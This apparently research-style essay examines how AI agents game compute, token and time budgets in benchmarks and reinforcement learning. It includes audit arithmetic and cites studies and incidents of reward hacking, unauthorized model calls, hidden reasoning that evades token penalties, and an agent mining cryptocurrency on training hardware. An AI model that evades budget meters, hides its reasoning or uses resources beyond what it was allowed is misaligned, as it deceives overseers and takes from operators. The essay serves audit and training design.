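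Some hacks are much easier to find. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark for coding agents, found that a language model detected clear cases very well and that adding hidden tests helped only slightly. METR used a classifier to search o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries for reasoning about reward hacking. The flagged examples that METR read did contain such reasoning, but METR didn't measure how many cases the classifier missed.

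Budget gaming often leaves two records that disagree, and an auditor can notice this by comparing them, without finding the command responsible. Bhadra, for example, compared the $51.08 that GateTruth's meter recorded for its first round with the bills from three providers, which came to the same total. Small amounts need a more detailed comparison. Opus 5's unauthorized requests on RSIGym would have added only six cents to a bill, but a list of the models it called would have included about a dozen it had no reason to use.

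### A worked audit

Suppose an agent has ten hours on one H100 to post-train a 4-billion-parameter model. This setup is similar to Rank and colleagues' benchmark, except that the agent buys GPU time from a service that charges per job. The auditor starts with three records that disagree.

| Record | Total GPU time | Training time of the final model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service's ledger | 9.4 hours | 2.5 hours |
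| Hardware log | 11.0 hours | not listed |
| Agent's report | not given | about 4 hours, on 240 million tokens |

According to the ledger, the run stayed within its cap, but according to the hardware log, it went an hour over. The auditor first looks through the list of jobs for the 1.6 hours missing from the ledger. The agent started 12 jobs, and for each one the ledger's clock started a minute after the GPU did, which accounts for 0.2 hours. The other 1.4 hours came from another job, which ran out of memory and wasn't recorded because the service counted only jobs that finished.

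An auditor can next check whether the final model could have received the training that the agent reported. At six operations per parameter per token, training on 240 million tokens takes about 5.8 × 10^18 operations. Finishing in 2.5 hours would have required 64% of the GPU's peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, but the agent's other jobs reached only about 40%. Finishing in 3.9 hours would have required 41%. The extra 1.4 hours match the length of the crashed job, and the file records confirm that the final job started from a model that the crashed job had saved, so the agent's report was accurate and the ledger was wrong.

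If the work had required more than the GPU's peak speed, either the report would have been false or some of the training would have happened elsewhere. The auditor would then have checked the network log and the providers' bills.

The records alone don't show whether the agent meant to get free time. A single memory error looks like an accident if the agent then included the crashed job's hours in its report. Several jobs crashing just before they finished, with the agent checking its balance after each one, would look deliberate.

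Even an accidental overrun requires a corrected score, because other agents had only ten hours. The cap should have stopped the final job an hour before it ended. If the agent saved its model regularly, the auditor can score the last version saved before then. Otherwise, the auditor can repeat the training with an hour less, which takes 2.9 GPU-hours and costs about $8. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, with *b* = 5, the extra hour added about half a point.

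The designer should then make the service count all GPU time against the budget, however a job ends, and check every other run that used the same ledger. Any agent whose jobs crashed may also have had uncounted GPU hours, even if its total looked normal.

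## Budgets in environments that train agents

An agent that games its budget in a benchmark gets one undeserved score. In a training environment, it may also learn to game its budget again, perhaps on other tasks.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose eight attempts each have a cap of 10 GPU-hours, and scores follow the logarithmic curve used earlier. Seven attempts keep to the cap and score 21.5, while the eighth uses ten extra, unrecorded GPU-hours and scores 25.0. The average is 21.9, so the eighth attempt is 3.1 points above it and the others are 0.4 below. Unless somebody detects the extra hours, training reinforces evading the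 cap and slightly discourages keeping to it.

Training also gives an agent far more chances than a benchmark does to find a gap by chance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists batches of 2,048 attempts for training on tool use. An exploit that occurs once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in a benchmark with 42 runs, but would average about two occurrences per batch in training.

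### Time limits and what comes after them

Most reinforcement learning takes place in episodes with a time limit. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two reasons for the limit. It may be part of the task, as when a research agent has ten hours to submit a model, or it may be there only to help training. For example, a robot that should walk indefinitely can practice for a few hundred steps at a time to encounter more varied situations.

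When a time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one simple example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1. After jumping, it loses a point on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this plan and does best by never jumping.

Agents that can see the remaining time sometimes learn odd behavior for the final moments. A simulated one-legged robot, rewarded largely for moving forward, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have made it fall over if the simulation had continued. A research agent trained against a visible deadline could learn similar habits, such as gambling on a risky change in the last hour or leaving code that nobody can build on.

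When the limit is only a convenience, the training algorithm should not treat the cutoff as the end. Many algorithms estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. They update that estimate toward a target:

- **At a real ending:** *r*
- **At a cutoff, or in the middle of an episode:** *r* + *γv*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the latest reward, *v*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached, and *γ* is a discount slightly below 1. Using the second target at a cutoff is called bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of 200.

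The choice of target affects whether training rewards acquiring resources, though Pardo and colleagues didn't study this. If the algorithm treats the end of a ten-hour budget as a real ending, a second GPU that the agent still controls at that point adds nothing further to its reward. If the algorithm bootstraps, the agent gets credit for the estimated value of its final position, which may well be higher if it has more resources. Drexler's bounded tasks therefore need an algorithm that treats the end of the budget as a real ending. Many current methods for training language models reward only the finished run and make no such estimates, so they also give no further credit for resources the agent still controls at the end.

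### Why training favors quick experiments

Running time can also distort training even when it isn't part of the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 MLE-bench tasks. The model wrote a complete program in each attempt and received the program's score as its reward. Several programs ran at once. Fast ones returned more results in the same period, and slow ones often timed out. On one text-classification task, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

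Suppose one program takes a minute and earns a reward of 0.5, while another takes ten minutes and earns 0.9. If a machine spends an hour running each, and every result changes the model in proportion to its reward, the quick program influences the model far more.

| | 1-minute program | 10-minute program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Updates in an hour | 60 | 6 |
| Total influence, unweighted | 30 | 5.4 |
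| Total influence, weighted by minutes | 30 | 54 |

The last row shows the correction that Yang and colleagues propose, which multiplies each update by the program's running time. The two programs' influence is then proportional to their rewards. In practice, they also divide by the average running time in the batch, so that a program that runs for very long doesn't cause a huge update.

With the correction, the model found slower programs that scored higher, such as ones using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Running times still tended to fall as training went on, possibly because weighting can't help a program that times out before returning a score.

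*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) penalizes each program for its running time so that training favors quick programs. The adjusted reward is *r* − *ρt*, where *r* is the program's original reward, *t* is its running time in minutes, and *ρ* is an estimate of the reward per minute that the agent could earn by using its time well. Suppose one program earns a reward of 0.5 in 1 minute and another earns 0.9 in 10 minutes. If *ρ* is 0.5, their adjusted rewards are 0 and −4.1, so training favors the quicker program.

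As with points per dollar, that preference is right only if results add up.

The time penalty also creates a loophole. A program that crashes on its first line gets no reward but takes almost no time, so its adjusted reward is about 0, far better than the slow program's. Tian and Yang closed the loophole by giving every failed program the time penalty for the full time limit, plus a penalty of 10 points.

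The method did well when total time was limited. On 22 MLE-bench tasks, it scored 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning given the same time, excluding the highest and lowest results. On an author-identification task, it produced a logistic regression program that finished in 5 seconds and had a lower error than the 13-second program from ordinary reinforcement learning. Quick programs aren't always less accurate, and an agent with little time can test more of them.

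### Penalties for tokens and tool calls

Developers also penalize agents for the tokens or tool calls they use, and must decide whether to penalize every attempt or only successful ones. *K2-Horizon* lists a penalty on all attempts in training for office-type work, but only on correct ones for tool use and search. If failed attempts are also penalized, a short failure gets a higher reward than a long one, which could teach the agent to give up early on hard tasks.

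*FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent whose training reward depends on whether it solves the task and how many tokens it uses. A successful run receives 1 if it uses at most *N* tokens. If it uses a larger number, *n*, it receives 1 − *α* ln(*n*/*N*), where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A run that solves the task but hits a limit on time, turns or tokens receives 0.5. A failed run receives 0, regardless of its length.

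*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even a penalty on successes alone can discourage good work. If four attempts all succeed and their rewards after the penalty are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.825. The last attempt is below average, so training makes it less likely, although it was correct. This may be acceptable on an easy task, but on a hard one the approach that uses more time or compute may be the only one that works reliably. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't fit the difficulty of the problem.

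Strong pressure to shorten answers can eliminate a model's useful reasoning. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give shorter answers. Its performance had stabilized by about step 200, but then declined as the answers kept shrinking. Eventually the model left its thinking section empty.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *CARE-PO* that a 27-billion-parameter agent trained with a conventional efficiency reward drifted toward making no tool calls at all. Some such rewards compare an agent with its own shortest correct attempt, so the standard gets stricter as its correct attempts get shorter. The drift is also hard to reverse, because once every attempt in a group makes no calls, comparing the attempts can't show the agent that calls are useful.

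Ye and colleagues instead fix a reference budget for each task before training, using another model's estimate of how many calls the task needs. The cost of an attempt is

*u* = (calls + repeated calls) / reference budget + share of the required evidence not found

On a task with a reference budget of four calls, an attempt that makes three calls, one of them a repeat, and misses half of the evidence has a cost of 1.5. An attempt with no calls has a cost of 1, the same as one that uses the whole budget and finds all the evidence, so guessing doesn't lower the cost. The cost then raises or lowers the reward by at most 50%, and partial credit for failures is small enough that a failure with the lowest cost always earns less than a success with the highest cost.

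The researchers tested agents of three sizes, each at a low and a high effort setting, on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. In five of the six cases, training raised the success rate and reduced the number of calls. In the sixth, the agent matched its original success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. None of the agents stopped making calls. On four other sets of questions, the middle-sized agent became less accurate.

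### Varying the budget between episodes

An agent that always trains with the same budget may learn a fixed routine instead of learning to plan. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave agents a randomly chosen budget in each episode and told them after every turn how much was left. The agents had 4 or 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Separate agents trained with budgets of steps, tokens or calls to the apps.

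The table shows five of the reward rules they compared. The last column shows how far each rule's success rate within budget was below the best rule's, averaged over all budgets and experiments.

| Rule in training | Success using half the budget | Success using 1.5 times the budget | Failure using 1.5 times the budget | Average shortfall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the run at the limit | 1 | stopped | stopped | 7.56 |
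| No reward if over budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Reward of −1 if over budget | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Charge for all spending | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Charge for how often and how far the agent overspends | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |

Stopping runs at the limit did worst of these five, although it is the usual way to enforce a budget. Training can discourage the actions that took a run over the limit if the run continues but earns no reward, whereas an agent whose run is stopped never experiences going over. Lamb and colleagues note that staying within a limit enforced this way is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop by itself.

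Agents trained with the reward of −1 generally kept to their budgets most reliably when the budgets were not enforced. But they succeeded less often within budget, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. Most comparisons used a single training run per rule, so the smaller differences in the last column mean little.

Training taught agents to use budget information. Before training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its episodes, even though it saw its balance after every turn. This fits Nabi and colleagues' finding that telling a model its budget did not clearly help without such training. The trained agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen and, with step budgets, to a different benchmark. None always stayed within budget, so software must still enforce any strict limit.

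### Thrift or evasion

Agents trained under a step budget can learn to do more in each step, and whether that is efficient or evades the budget depends on what the designer wanted to limit. In AppWorld, one step can contain several calls to the apps. Agents trained under step budgets made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32, while an agent trained only to succeed made about one. The prompt had recommended combining calls, so this was good planning. If the designer had used steps as a rough measure of the load on the apps, the agents would have learned to get around the budget.

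Some training teaches models to evade measures meant to save tokens. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined models that can either think at length before answering or answer directly. To save tokens, developers had given a higher reward for correct direct answers. The software counted an answer as direct if the model closed its thinking section immediately, so a model could close the section and then do its thinking in the answer. In an early stage of one such model, AutoThink, answers counted as direct on competition mathematics problems averaged 10,845 tokens, only about 9% fewer than the 11,976 for answers with thinking, and correct ones still earned the higher reward.

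Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit for direct answers to each problem, at twice the average length of the final solutions the model wrote after thinking. A single limit for all problems had worked poorly, because thinking about an easy problem can take fewer tokens than writing out the solution to a hard one. Direct answers over the limit got a penalty even when correct. With this rule, the models used about half as many tokens as before training and became more accurate. On every test set, fewer than 10% of their direct answers contained hidden thinking.

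This repair changed what the reward measured. Penalizing an agent whenever a monitor catches it cheating could instead teach it to hide the cheating, and penalizing power-seeking carries the same risk. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program. For a budget, that means fixing the meter that tracks usage and discarding the affected attempts so they don't influence training.

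Several comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning makes cheating more common in general. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks with eight opportunities to cheat, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. The later model cheated more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest.

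The models may have learned to cheat because cheating earned rewards in training, or reinforcement learning may have given them a style of reasoning that makes them notice more shortcuts. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The later models were also more capable, and some of the earlier ones made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to cheat.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, presented at ICML in 2026, found a much larger difference between two related models. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had far more reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. Both came from the same base model, but V3 also had other training, which may have discouraged cheating. The amount of reinforcement learning can't be the only factor, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 0% of cases and its developer also uses reinforcement learning. Simple changes to the environment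 that made cheating harder cut the rate by 87.7% without reducing success on the tasks.

The two comparisons make it plausible that an agent trained with a faulty meter would look for similar faults elsewhere. But neither tested budgets, and the increases could have come entirely from training on tasks without any budget.

### What nobody has measured

Alibaba's *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, which was not part of its task. One incident isn't enough to tell whether a particular budget rule makes such behavior more or less likely.

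None of the studies discussed here varied the budget rule in training and then measured whether the agents sought more resources elsewhere. Lamb and colleagues varied the rule, but they measured only success and compliance. It is therefore unknown whether training under a cap makes an agent less likely to seek more compute, has no effect, or makes it better at finding compute that doesn't count toward the cap.

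To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with no budget, a hard cutoff, or a penalty for exceeding the budget. Under each budget rule, some copies would have an accurate meter and others a meter with a known gap. The researchers would then give every copy new tasks where using an unguarded second GPU would raise the score, tell it not to use that GPU, and count how often it did. Comparing the copies with accurate meters would show how the budget rule affects unauthorized use, and the remaining copies would show how much a gap in the meter adds to it.

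The experiment would need many runs if violations are rare. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 6% rate would require about 370 test runs per group. Each group should also include several separately trained copies, because a single copy might develop an unusual behavior by chance. Small models and short tasks would make the experiment feasible, though the results might not apply to a frontier agent given a week to work.
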